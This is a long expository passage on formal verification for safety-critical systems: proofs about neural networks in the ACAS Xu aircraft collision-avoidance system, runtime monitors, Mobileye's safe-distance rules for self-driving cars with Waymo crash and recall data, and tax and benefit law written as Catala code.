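Most of the combinations never need checking. In the example, two units could have four combinations of modes, but comparing *x*₁ with *x*₂ once determined the modes of both. The Reluplex algorithm therefore delays splitting units into cases. It first searches for a counterexample while letting units temporarily break the max(0, *z*) rule, then repairs them one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing it repeatedly. Katz and colleagues often found that after they split about 10% of the units, the resulting bounds fixed the modes of all the others.

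Newer tools start from better bounds. For *z* between −1 and 1, max(0, *z*) never rises above the straight line (*z* + 1)/2. Using that line for both units in the example gives

*y* ≤ (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 + (*x*₂ − *x*₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel, and the proof needs no split. In larger networks the lines lose some precision at every layer, so the tools alternate between lines and splits. They compute bounds with lines, split a unit if the bounds are too loose, and compute tighter lines for each half.

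### What the 2017 study proved and refuted

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Two properties, covering slightly different conditions, require that a network never output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. Both held for all 42 networks checked. Another requires a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left, and it held for the one network concerned. The first property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away and much slower. Proving it for 41 networks took more than four and a half days of computing. The program ran out of time on four other networks, and also on the seventh property.

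Two properties failed, for different reasons. The second property on the list requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks. Katz and colleagues report that, on inspection, the behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advice. The error was in the specification, so the developers had no reason to change the networks.

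The eighth property states that when vertical separation is large after a weak left turn, the network should output "clear of conflict" or another weak left. Reluplex found an input for which the network gave neither output, contradicting the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

In both cases the mathematics produced a valid counterexample, and people had to decide whether to correct the network or the requirement. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) uses collision avoidance to argue that specification is harder than verification. It warns that even an expert in these systems might not think of every corner case.

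The computing has become far easier since then. The standard test set now has 186 pairs of a network and a property. In 2026 three tools settled all 186, each in less than two minutes. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* (2026) presents the check as a worked example for users of the company's commercial software.

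### How far the tools reach

Those 2026 results come from VNN-COMP, an annual contest for programs that verify neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 teams entered 13 tools and tried them on 30 sets of problems. The previous year's contest had 8 teams and 25 sets (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the problems in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample.

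Many of the properties concern *robustness*, the requirement that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. Others limit the errors of networks that predict flows in a power grid, or require a controller to keep a small drone stable.

| Problem set | Parameters per network | Property | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Collision-avoidance advice | 186 of 186 |
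| Sentence screening | 4,000 | Robustness to rewording | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Large image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | Robustness to pixel changes | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Robustness to pixel changes | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Robustness to pixel changes | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Robustness to pixel changes | 36 of 45, all refuted |

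A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Small changes to one photograph leave most of a network's units fixed on or off, so verifying even a network with 138 million parameters may take few splits. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. They belong to the same broad family as large language models, and their designers had to make them unusually shallow and narrow for the tools to handle them.

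Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues complain in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that verified models are not real models, since language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters. Even 100 billion would be more than 700 times the size of the largest network in the competition. Even a faster tool would also need a property to prove. The sentence-screening problems are the closest the competition comes to chatbots, and one of their two networks has to recognise when a user is asking whether the chatbot is human. A language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and the tools verify only the small network that classifies those numbers. Each property covers a box that contains several rewordings of one sentence, and α,β-CROWN refuted 662 of the 1,080 properties. But a counterexample is a point in the box, and the language model might not convert any actual sentence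 into that point.

Making a network more robust can also make it less accurate. One set of networks in the competition was trained with methods designed to make proofs easier. The best of them on small colour images classified 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could guarantee the right answer under tiny pixel changes for at most 66%. For changes four times as large, similar networks had an accuracy of about 57% and a guaranteed share of about 35%.

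The tools themselves belong to the trusted base. If a tool reports a counterexample, anyone can run the network on it and see whether the requirement fails. If a tool reports that a property holds, it usually doesn't supply a separate proof that a small checker could examine, as Lean and Rocq do. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a longer-term goal. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such failure. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although the AI tool Claude Code had written it in two months.

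Some mistakes would be hard to catch. On the vision transformers, one tool reported that all 200 properties held, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. That might be a real advance, but the problem set's designers warn that the set may fail to expose faulty tools, because they removed the images for which they could find counterexamples. Rounding can also cause mistakes, because many of the methods treat a network's numbers as exact, while a real network rounds them. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their precautions against rounding errors in Reluplex did not guarantee a correct result.

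### From one piece of advice to a whole encounter

Each of the ten ACAS Xu properties concerns a single output at a single moment, but whether two aircraft stay apart depends on a long series of outputs and on how both aircraft move in between. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* (Genin, Papusha and colleagues) lists this cumulative effect among the main difficulties. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) notes that researchers usually check these networks *open-loop*, without modelling the aircraft's motion, and proposes a *closed-loop* test in which each turn changes the next input.

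Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, had already tried something similar with networks modelled on ACAS X. They used Reluplex and a related tool to bound what the network could output in a given situation. From those bounds they calculated every position the aircraft could reach next, then repeated the calculation to find all the ways an encounter could end. They could prove these networks safe if both aircraft moved within certain limits. Looser limits made unsafe encounters possible, but adjustments such as making the network quicker to raise an alarm could restore the guarantee.

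Other closed-loop results are also mostly encouraging. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (2023) covers five of the 45 ACAS Xu networks and the switching between them, and reports a guarantee of safety in every scenario proposed. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) aims for a limit on the probability of an accident, which corresponds to a value of *e* above zero in the bound *e* + *d*. But in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues worked out where each piece of advice would be safe and found thousands of situations in which a trial network gave unsafe advice.

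The world model in a closed-loop proof has to include limits on how sharply each aircraft can turn and how far off a position reading can be, along with the assumption that a person or system follows the advice. If a remote pilot responds ten seconds late, or an intruder turns harder than the model allows, the theorem no longer covers the encounter. Engineers have to study recorded flights and measure sensor errors to narrow this gap between the model and reality.

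*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a check of a different network, from Boeing. Cofer, Cong Liu and Denis Osipychev ran the check with Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. The Boeing network learned by trial and error in a simulator rather than by copying a table. The simulator penalised it for coming within 2,000 metres of the other aircraft and rewarded it for returning to its route. The network had already flown in a test with two real aeroplanes.

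Marabou confirmed that the network always turns away when the two aircraft fly side by side in the same direction and are dangerously close, less than 2,750 metres apart. The team had specified what the network should do in this and five other situations, and in each of the other five Marabou found inputs for which the network did something else. At the 2,000-metre limit, the network could also fail to turn away from an approaching intruder when turning would have stopped the gap from shrinking. In another test, a small change in the inputs switched the output from a strong left turn to a right turn, which might make an aircraft swing back and forth.

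The probable cause was that the simulator had rarely put the network in these situations during training, so the counterexamples are useful as new training data. Each is a snapshot, and the analysis did not establish that a flight could reach it. They therefore do not show how dangerous the network would be in service, which somebody still has to judge.

### Cameras and the missing formula

The inputs to ACAS Xu are a few numbers with clear meanings, so an engineer can write "the intruder is directly ahead" as a range of angles. For an aircraft that finds the runway with a camera, the specification would need to define which of all possible images show a runway. Nobody can write that formula, for the same reason that nobody can define a cat or a person in terms of pixels. Cofer calls perception a strong point of neural networks and also the hardest thing to verify, because the networks are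 large and the requirements are missing.

Engineers can partly avoid having to define a runway by specifying robustness instead. They take a photograph that a person has labelled and require the network to give the same label to every image that differs from it only slightly. This covers only images close to photographs that somebody has already labelled, and the differences allowed can be very small. One VNN-COMP problem set concerns an indoor robot whose camera moves a little, and Ladner and colleagues give the example of a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre. The tools settle up to 99 of 100 problems in that set. But a proof about such a shift implies nothing about how the network behaves when the camera is a metre to the left or its lens is dirty.

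Another approach is to put a model of the camera into the proof. One of the competition's networks steers an aircraft along a taxiway using images. Researchers put a second network in front of it to generate the image the camera might see, given the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers that stand for changes in the surroundings. The combined network has only four inputs, and engineers can write requirements about those. In 2026 nine tools settled all 60 problems of this kind. The image generator is a trained network that nobody can fully specify, and the proof depends on whether its images cover what a real camera would see, including rain, glare and a truck parked in the wrong place.

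The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US expert committee, gives 97% as the best accuracy on a standard image-recognition test, which is an error rate of 3%. A safety-critical system commonly has to keep its error rate to one in a billion, 30 million times lower. The comparison is rough, since a single misread photograph seldom causes an accident. The committee concludes that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close this gap, and that engineers must design systems that stay safe when the network is wrong, for example by adding radar.

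Extra sensors help most if they fail independently. If each sensor missed an obstacle 3% of the time and the misses were unrelated, six sensors would all miss it with probability 0.03⁶, or about 0.7 in a billion. But fog or darkness can affect several sensors at once, and then we can't simply multiply their individual probabilities.

### A monitor and a backup

*Runtime assurance* is a way to use a network without proving anything about it. A monitor checks the system as it runs and switches control to a simpler backup if the network is about to cause a violation. Engineers can write the monitor and the backup as conventional software, which is much easier to verify than a large network.

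The safety argument, like the proofs about software libraries, uses an invariant. Let *S* be the set of situations from which the backup can keep the aircraft apart, and suppose the flight starts in *S*. Once a second, the monitor computes every situation that could arise during the next second if the network stays in control. The network may continue only if all of them are in *S*. Otherwise, the backup takes over at once. The situation is still in *S* at that point, so the backup can keep the aircraft apart whatever the network has done.

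Suppose that two aircraft approach each other at 120 metres a second and must stay at least 2,000 metres apart, and that the backup needs up to 20 seconds to stop the gap from shrinking. In that time the gap could shrink by 2,400 metres, so the backup must start while the aircraft are at least 4,400 metres apart. Since the monitor checks only once a second, it has to act at 4,520 metres. If position readings can be wrong by 200 metres, it has to act at 4,720 metres.

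The Boeing network flew with this kind of arrangement. Software from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, predicted the paths that would result from the network's plan and a backup plan, assessed both, and chose one. The demonstrations included an encounter with a moving storm cell and a run with a deliberately defective network.

The monitor still depends on a world model, which must include where the intruder is and how it could move. In the Boeing demonstration the intruder's position came from ADS-B, a radio signal in which an aircraft broadcasts its own location. An aircraft with a broken transmitter could be invisible to both the network and the monitor. A monitor with wide safety margins may also take over so often that the network is of little use. The monitor also needs a safe backup to switch to, which is harder to provide for an aircraft than for a car that can brake to a halt.

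For complicated systems, working out the set *S* is itself a research problem. Researchers can train a small network to mark out the safe region, then verify that network over the whole range of situations. Britain's Safeguarded AI programme also includes this idea. VNN-COMP has 12 problems of this type, each using two to six quantities to describe the situation, and three tools solved them all.

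### What certifiers ask for

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its European counterpart, EASA, have long relied on largely the same methods for flight software. Developers write requirements, test the program against them, trace each piece of code to a requirement, and measure how much of the code the tests ran. Cofer explains that these methods fail for neural networks because a handful of tests can run every line of a network's code without revealing much about its behaviour, and no individual weight corresponds to a requirement.

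In February 2023 EASA published draft guidance on what it calls learning assurance, and a committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE was drafting a similar industry standard. As Cofer summarises that standard, developers first define the *operational design domain*, the range of conditions in which the system should work, and show that their training data represents it completely. Then they look for unintended behaviour by examining how the network responds to inputs between its training examples, to small disturbances, and to conditions near the edge of the domain. Finally they show that the version installed on the aircraft behaves like the one they checked. Formal verification can help with the second and third steps. Collins's 2023 study with EASA, on a network that predicts how long an aircraft part will last, proposed using formal verification to meet some of the objectives.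 But people have to decide whether the domain is defined correctly and whether the data covers it.

Cofer suggests starting where the assurance problem is easiest. If a failure would be minor, ordinary testing may be enough. If it would be catastrophic, Cofer would for now allow only networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs, and would accept a proof, a conventional mathematical argument or extremely dense testing as evidence against unintended behaviour. ACAS Xu fits that description, unlike camera systems, and its network is optional because the table can be used instead.

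The National Academies committee also wants better verification tools, and says that research should go beyond making them handle larger networks. Most of its other requests concern what happens when the assumptions fail. A component should detect when an input lies outside what it learned, and report its uncertainty accurately enough for the rest of the system to act on it. Engineers should be able to trace an error back to the training data or to a breach of the operating conditions. When something new appears in service, they should collect data on it and retrain the component. The committee also asks developers to disclose their test methods and regulators to publish performance data, so that people outside the company can judge the risk. The committee did not study how pilots, operators and developers affect safety, which the National Academies describe as important enough to need its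 own deep and broad treatment.

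## Safe-distance rules for self-driving cars

Aircraft can stay thousands of metres apart, but cars in neighbouring lanes pass within a metre or two of each other, so no rule could protect a car from everything nearby drivers might do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car on a busy motorway with others on every side. If one of them swerves into it, the car has nowhere to go, and the only way to rule out that situation is to leave the car parked. The three researchers, at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, therefore aimed for a car that never *causes* a crash. They call their approach Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

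RSS is an interpretation of the duty of care, the principle in tort law that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Courts settle what is reasonable case by case. RSS replaces this with five common-sense rules and gives each a mathematical form:

1. Don't run into the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way if another driver fails to give it.
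4. Take care where you can't see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, do so.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a proof because they thought test driving could never provide enough evidence. They estimated that human drivers have one fatal crash per million hours, and guessed that the public would accept machines only at one per billion. Testing a car for a billion hours at 30 miles an hour would mean driving 30 billion miles, and developers would have to start again whenever they changed the planning software. A clean record can also be luck, because a car that causes a fatal crash once in a million hours on average has a 37% chance of completing a million hours without one.

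### The following distance

Suppose one car follows another in the same lane. The front car suddenly brakes hard while the rear car, which has not yet reacted, is still speeding up. The safe distance is the gap at which the two cars would just avoid touching once both had stopped:

*d* = max(0, *v_r* *t* + *a* *t*²/2 + (*v_r* + *a* *t*)²/(2 *b_min*) − *v_f*²/(2 *b_max*))

- *v_r* and *v_f* are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
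- *t* is the response time, before the rear car starts to brake.
- *a* is the most that the rear car accelerates during that time.
- *b_min* is the least that the rear car brakes afterwards.
- *b_max* is the most that the front car brakes.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers while it responds, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the front car's braking distance.

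Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with *t* = 1 second, *a* = 2 m/s² and *b_max* = 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 31 metres and reaches 32 m/s. The front car stops in 900/16, or about 56 metres. If *b_min* is 4 m/s², the rear car needs another 1,024/8 = 128 metres to stop, so *d* is about 103 metres. If *b_min* is 6 m/s², it needs about 85 metres, and *d* is about 60 metres.

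The proof of this formula assumes that *b_min* is smaller than *b_max*, but the stated result omits this condition. Suppose an engineer fits excellent brakes, sets *b_min* to 8, and assumes that the front car brakes at no more than 4. The formula then gives a safe distance of zero. But the rear car would gain 7.5 metres on the front car before its better brakes made up for its delay in braking, so the cars would collide if they started less than 7.5 metres apart.

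### Why no collision follows

Under RSS, a situation is *dangerous* when the gap is smaller than *d*, and the rear car must then make a *proper response*. For the first *t* seconds of danger, it may accelerate at no more than *a*. After that, it must brake at *b_min* or harder until the gap is safe or it has stopped. A stopped car must not set off again while the gap is unsafe.

The proof that the rear car never hits the front one is an induction, much like the invariants used for software libraries:

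1. The rear car sets off only when the gap is safe.
2. While the gap stays safe there is no collision, because the gap has to become unsafe before the cars can touch.
3. At the moment the gap becomes unsafe, it still equals *d*. The rear car now responds properly, and *d* is by definition large enough for a car that does so.
4. The danger ends when the gap is safe again, or the rear car stops and waits until it is. Both lead back to step 2.

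When there are many cars on the road, RSS calculates the limit that each places on a given car's acceleration and applies the strictest. This works only because the duties never conflict. If a front car also had to speed up whenever another car approached fast from behind, a car between two others might have to brake and accelerate at the same time.

The same reasoning covers sideways movement. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both along the road and across it, so each car responds in whichever direction became unsafe last. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if every car on a multi-lane road always responds properly, no two cars collide. They extend the definitions to junctions, car parks and pedestrians. Even when other drivers break the rule, a car that follows it is guaranteed not to hit the car in front, provided the car in front doesn't reverse or brake harder than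 *b_max*.

That proof was written for human readers. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) classes it as informal and cites a later formal version. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains that RSS measures position along and across a lane and so ignores the shape of the road. This is partly why the world model is simple enough for formal treatment.

These theorems are about the rule, and engineers still have to make a particular car obey it. One way is to use a runtime monitor, like the one on the Boeing aircraft, that switches to the backup when the gap becomes unsafe.

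### Choosing the numbers

The theorem is equally valid with *b_min* at 4 or 6 m/s², so it doesn't establish whether 60 metres is enough. If engineers choose 6, the gap is 60 metres, almost exactly the two seconds that many driving instructors teach. But if the rear car's brakes manage only 4 on the day and the front car makes an emergency stop, the rear car hits it at about 66 km/h. Choosing 4 avoids this but leaves a gap of more than three seconds, which other drivers will be tempted to fill.

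The table gives the safe distance at 30 m/s under various assumptions. The last column shows how many five-metre cars an hour could use one lane if each kept exactly that distance.

| Assumptions (otherwise as above) | Safe distance | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| *b_min* = 6 | 60 m | 1,660 |
| *b_min* = 4 | 103 m | 1,000 |
| *b_min* = 4, response time of 2 seconds | 152 m | 690 |
| *b_min* = 4, no limit on the front car's braking | 159 m | 660 |
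| *b_min* = 2 (rear car on ice, front car on dry road) | 231 m | 460 |

If the rule assumes no limit on how hard the front car can brake, the rear car has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think traffic could not flow normally that way, and want regulators to set reasonable values. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes the choice as a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness", since what drivers can reasonably expect of one another varies from place to place.

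The engineering association IEEE has standardised part of this choice. Its standard IEEE 2846, published in 2022 and amended in 2025, defines a minimum set of assumptions about how other road users can reasonably be expected to behave, including the hardest the car in front will brake. IEEE requires developers to consider these assumptions when they build safety models such as RSS. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, describes ways to find values for the assumptions, update them as a traffic scene changes, and check them. IEEE warns that following this document does not guarantee that the whole system is safe.

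### Where the assumptions can fail

The formula assumes the gap and both speeds are known. If the sensors measure the front car's speed as 30 m/s when it is 28, the calculated distance is about 7 metres too short. If they miss the front car, the system never applies the rule.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle sensing with statistics instead, using at least two independent subsystems to detect each object. Two subsystems that each made a dangerous mistake in one hour out of 30,000 would together meet the one-in-a-billion target if, as with the aircraft sensors, their mistakes were unrelated. The researchers estimate that developers could validate such a design on about 100,000 hours of recorded driving.

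Ice changes the braking figures used to calculate a safe distance. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that few people would want to use a car that always kept the distance needed on an icy hill. The car can instead identify the current conditions and use matching figures, but the safety guarantee then depends on the car identifying those conditions correctly.

Other hazards don't involve a car in front, so keeping a perfect following distance doesn't prevent them. In May 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, recalled its cars because they might slow down for a flooded lane on faster roads but not stop. Driving into such water can cause loss of control, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

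For pedestrians, RSS uses the same kind of calculation with different numbers. With a response time of half a second and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², someone standing still needs a margin of 50 centimetres. The paper gives about 15 metres for someone running at 10 km/h, but the same calculation gives about 5, so the 15-metre figure looks like an error.

A larger difficulty is that the rules determine who is responsible, while people mainly want nobody to be hurt. RSS allows a car with a green light to proceed as if a pedestrian waiting at a red one will stay on the pavement. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the pedestrian is to blame and the car has broken no rule.

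Pedestrians hidden from view are an even harder case. In January 2026, a Waymo car near a school in Santa Monica, California, struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, that the child had minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation.

A car with a response time of half a second and braking of 6 m/s² could go no faster than 19 km/h if it had to be able to stop for a child who might appear 5 metres ahead. It would have to keep to that speed along every street lined with parked cars. RSS does not assume that every hidden space contains the worst possible hazard, so somebody has to decide which hidden hazards are reasonable to expect.

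When another driver breaks the rules, the fifth rule requires the car to swerve or brake if that would prevent a crash without breaching its duties to anyone else. The car chooses its manoeuvre by assuming that the other driver will carry on as before. Sometimes no such manoeuvre exists, and then RSS can establish only that the crash was the other driver's fault.

### Counting crashes

Crash statistics are more useful than the 2017 paper predicted, at least for injuries. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table compares the number of crashes they had with the number expected if average human drivers had driven the same distance in the same areas.

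| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 15 | 404 | −96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 88 | 169 | −48% |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and calculates human crash rates from police records and estimates of miles driven. It adjusts the human rates to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For crashes causing any injury, it also adjusts for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in these crashes would be about 74%. Waymo publishes the data, and the method has passed peer review.

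The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The human rates include drunk and distracted drivers, so they are easier to beat than the rate for sober, attentive drivers would be. Waymo has not driven enough to compare deaths separately, and its total mileage is still less than a hundredth of the 30 billion miles in the 2017 calculation. The figures also cover only one company.

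Despite these limits, crash counts include failures that a theorem about following distance would miss. An overlooked pedestrian, a worn brake and a software bug all count if someone gets hurt. Crash counts also directly estimate P(*H*) in the bound P(*H*) ≤ *e* + *d*, so nobody has to guess *d*, the chance that an assumption fails.

However, crash rates are averages over past driving. Waymo pools crashes from many software releases because each release has too few miles to be assessed separately. If its assumptions hold, the theorem applies to every combination of speeds and to a new release from its first mile.

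The theorem also specifies who had to do what, whereas Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. This matters most for rear-end crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes and show the smallest improvement. A car that follows RSS perfectly can still be hit from behind, so the total of 88 does not measure how well Waymo's cars keep their distance.

### Stopped school buses

Some dangerous driving barely shows up in crash statistics. In Texas, as in other US states, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights while children get on or off. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly drove past such buses. NHTSA describes one car that turned in front of a bus, close to students getting off.

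Waymo explained the cause in December, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a feature to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. After a software release in August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior, a car that had correctly stopped for a bus sometimes classified itself as an obstruction and drove on. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It updated the software on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

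This fits Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' warning that a change to the software can invalidate the evidence from earlier miles. But RSS would not necessarily have prevented the problem. Passing a stopped bus does not breach a safe distance if no child is near the car's path, so the theorem could hold while the car broke the law. If engineers had instead specified that the car must stay stopped while a bus's stop arm is out, an attempt to prove that property could have shown that the feature for priority vehicles conflicted with it.

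Such a proof would still have depended on the car correctly identifying that the stop arm was out. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident in Austin on 12 January, after the software fix. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop.

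In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Opening a review does not establish that the fix failed. But people outside the company, some with cameras on their buses, found a fault that injury statistics would have missed, and they didn't need a formula to recognise it.

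### The careful and competent driver

British law judges human drivers against the standard of a "careful and competent" driver, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains. The Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The Act requires the transport secretary to publish safety principles designed to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads become safer overall. Before authorising a vehicle, the secretary must consider these principles in deciding whether it can drive itself safely and legally.

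The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) includes a draft that the government published for consultation in June 2026. The draft's ten principles describe how vehicles should behave, for example by obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adapting to road and weather conditions, and acting in ways that other road users can predict. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has helped adapt its examiners' assessment framework to self-driving vehicles.

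The department considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a required percentage reduction in collisions. Britain has no large driverless fleet to supply the data, crash rates vary between types of road, and nobody knows a vehicle's crash record before it is authorised. Some respondents to an earlier consultation wanted a standard higher than "careful and competent", but the department found no agreed definition of a higher standard and expected that setting one would delay the technology.

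Under the draft, a developer that compares its vehicles with human drivers should use sober, attentive and law-abiding British drivers in similar places. Waymo's comparison with average American drivers would not meet that condition. Waymo has a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard, but it can't easily calculate a crash rate for real drivers of that kind because nobody records how many miles they drive.

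The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. When it opened, the government still had to consult on the details of authorisation. Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) noted that ministers had not yet listed any vehicle as automated under an earlier Act, passed in 2018.

An examiner who applies the British standard can fail a car for following too closely in heavy rain without choosing a value for *b_min*. The examiner can also object to a car that passes a stopped bus or frightens cyclists without touching them. But two examiners might disagree about a 60-metre gap, and each can observe only a small sample of a car's driving. Once somebody has decided how hard the cars can brake, the RSS formula gives the same answer every time and covers every speed.

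## Benefit and tax law written as computer code

An examiner has to judge whether a driver is "careful and competent", but other parts of the law set out calculations. A tax statute may state how many days someone must have owned a house, how much of the profit is exempt from tax and what rate applies to the rest. People who write such statutes directly as programs call this *rules as code*.

Governments already run this kind of law on computers, sometimes badly. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) describes a French military payroll with 174 bonuses and supplements, which three rewriting projects failed to modernise. Some military families received 3 cents in pay, and others learned years later that they owed the state enormous sums. In French agencies, lawyers usually write a detailed description of the statute in ordinary language, and programmers turn it into code, often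 without going back to the statute. Staff at one agency told the researchers that programmers spent hours on the phone asking lawyers what the description meant.

### One clause at a time

Catala is a programming language designed for writing benefit and tax law as code. A lawyer and a programmer go through the statute together, and each paragraph stays in the file with its code directly below it.

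Merigoux and colleagues demonstrate this on section 121 of the US tax code, which exempts profit from the sale of a main home. Paragraph (a) grants the exemption to people who owned the home and used it as their main home for at least two of the previous five years. Paragraph (b) caps the exemption at $250,000, and later raises the cap to $500,000 for married couples who file jointly and meet certain conditions. A qualifying couple with a $400,000 profit owes no tax on it, but a program that applied only the first cap would tax them on $150,000.

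Writing the code forces people to settle details that are easy to miss when reading. A regulation counts a year as 365 days, so "two years" means 730 days, one day less than two calendar years that include a leap day. The periods of ownership and use don't have to overlap, so the program keeps two lists of dates. Four two-hour sessions covered about 15% of the section, including its most common exceptions.

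Statutes tend to give the general rule first and the exceptions later, sometimes pages later. Catala handles this with a version of *default logic*. To find a value, the program checks the exceptions first. If exactly one applies, the program uses it, and if none applies, it uses the general rule. If two apply and neither ranks above the other, it stops and reports a conflict.

Take an invented family benefit with three articles:

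1. A family receives €100 a month.
2. As an exception, a family with an income above €60,000 a year receives €25.
3. As an exception, a family in an overseas territory receives €120.

A mainland family on €40,000 gets €100, and one on €70,000 gets €25. An overseas family on €40,000 gets €120. For an overseas family on €70,000, both exceptions apply, so the program stops. This conflict is a gap in the law, so the programmer shouldn't settle it alone. If the legislature decides that the overseas rule wins, the programmer marks article 3 as an exception to article 2, and the family gets €120.

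After that change, someone can prove that every family receives exactly one amount and that nobody receives less than €25. Other reasonable-sounding properties are false, such as that a pay rise never leaves a family worse off. A mainland family whose income rises from €60,000 to €60,001 loses €75 a month, or €900 a year. Someone trying to prove this property would find the counterexample, and legislators would have to decide whether to accept it. The real French family benefits have a special rule for households just above a threshold.

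Merigoux and colleagues' proof concerns the language, not any statute. They used the proof assistant F* to show that the step of Catala's compiler that turns exceptions into ordinary code preserves their meaning. The proof took 3,500 lines and a month of one person's work. It leaves out some features of the language, and the compiler that people run is a separate program. The proved and working versions of this step are only about 100 lines each, so the researchers compared them side by side.

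Only people who know the law can confirm that the code matches the statute. The researchers reversed a "less than or equal" sign in the code, then asked 18 French law students who had never programmed to check it against the law. At the end of the two-hour session, seven said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required, and two of those seven had spotted the error. The researchers call this very encouraging for beginners, but the other five were ready to certify a faulty program.

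### A missing rule in the French simulator

The same team translated the whole French family benefits calculation, which comes from 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. Their program gave the same answers as the official online simulator in every case they could compare. The simulator did not cover children in the care of social services, so the team read its source code, part of the open-source project OpenFisca, and found that it ignored article L755-12, under which the income cap does not apply to single-child families in overseas territories. OpenFisca's maintainers corrected the code. The test cases had not exposed the fault, and people found it only by reading two versions of the law side by side.

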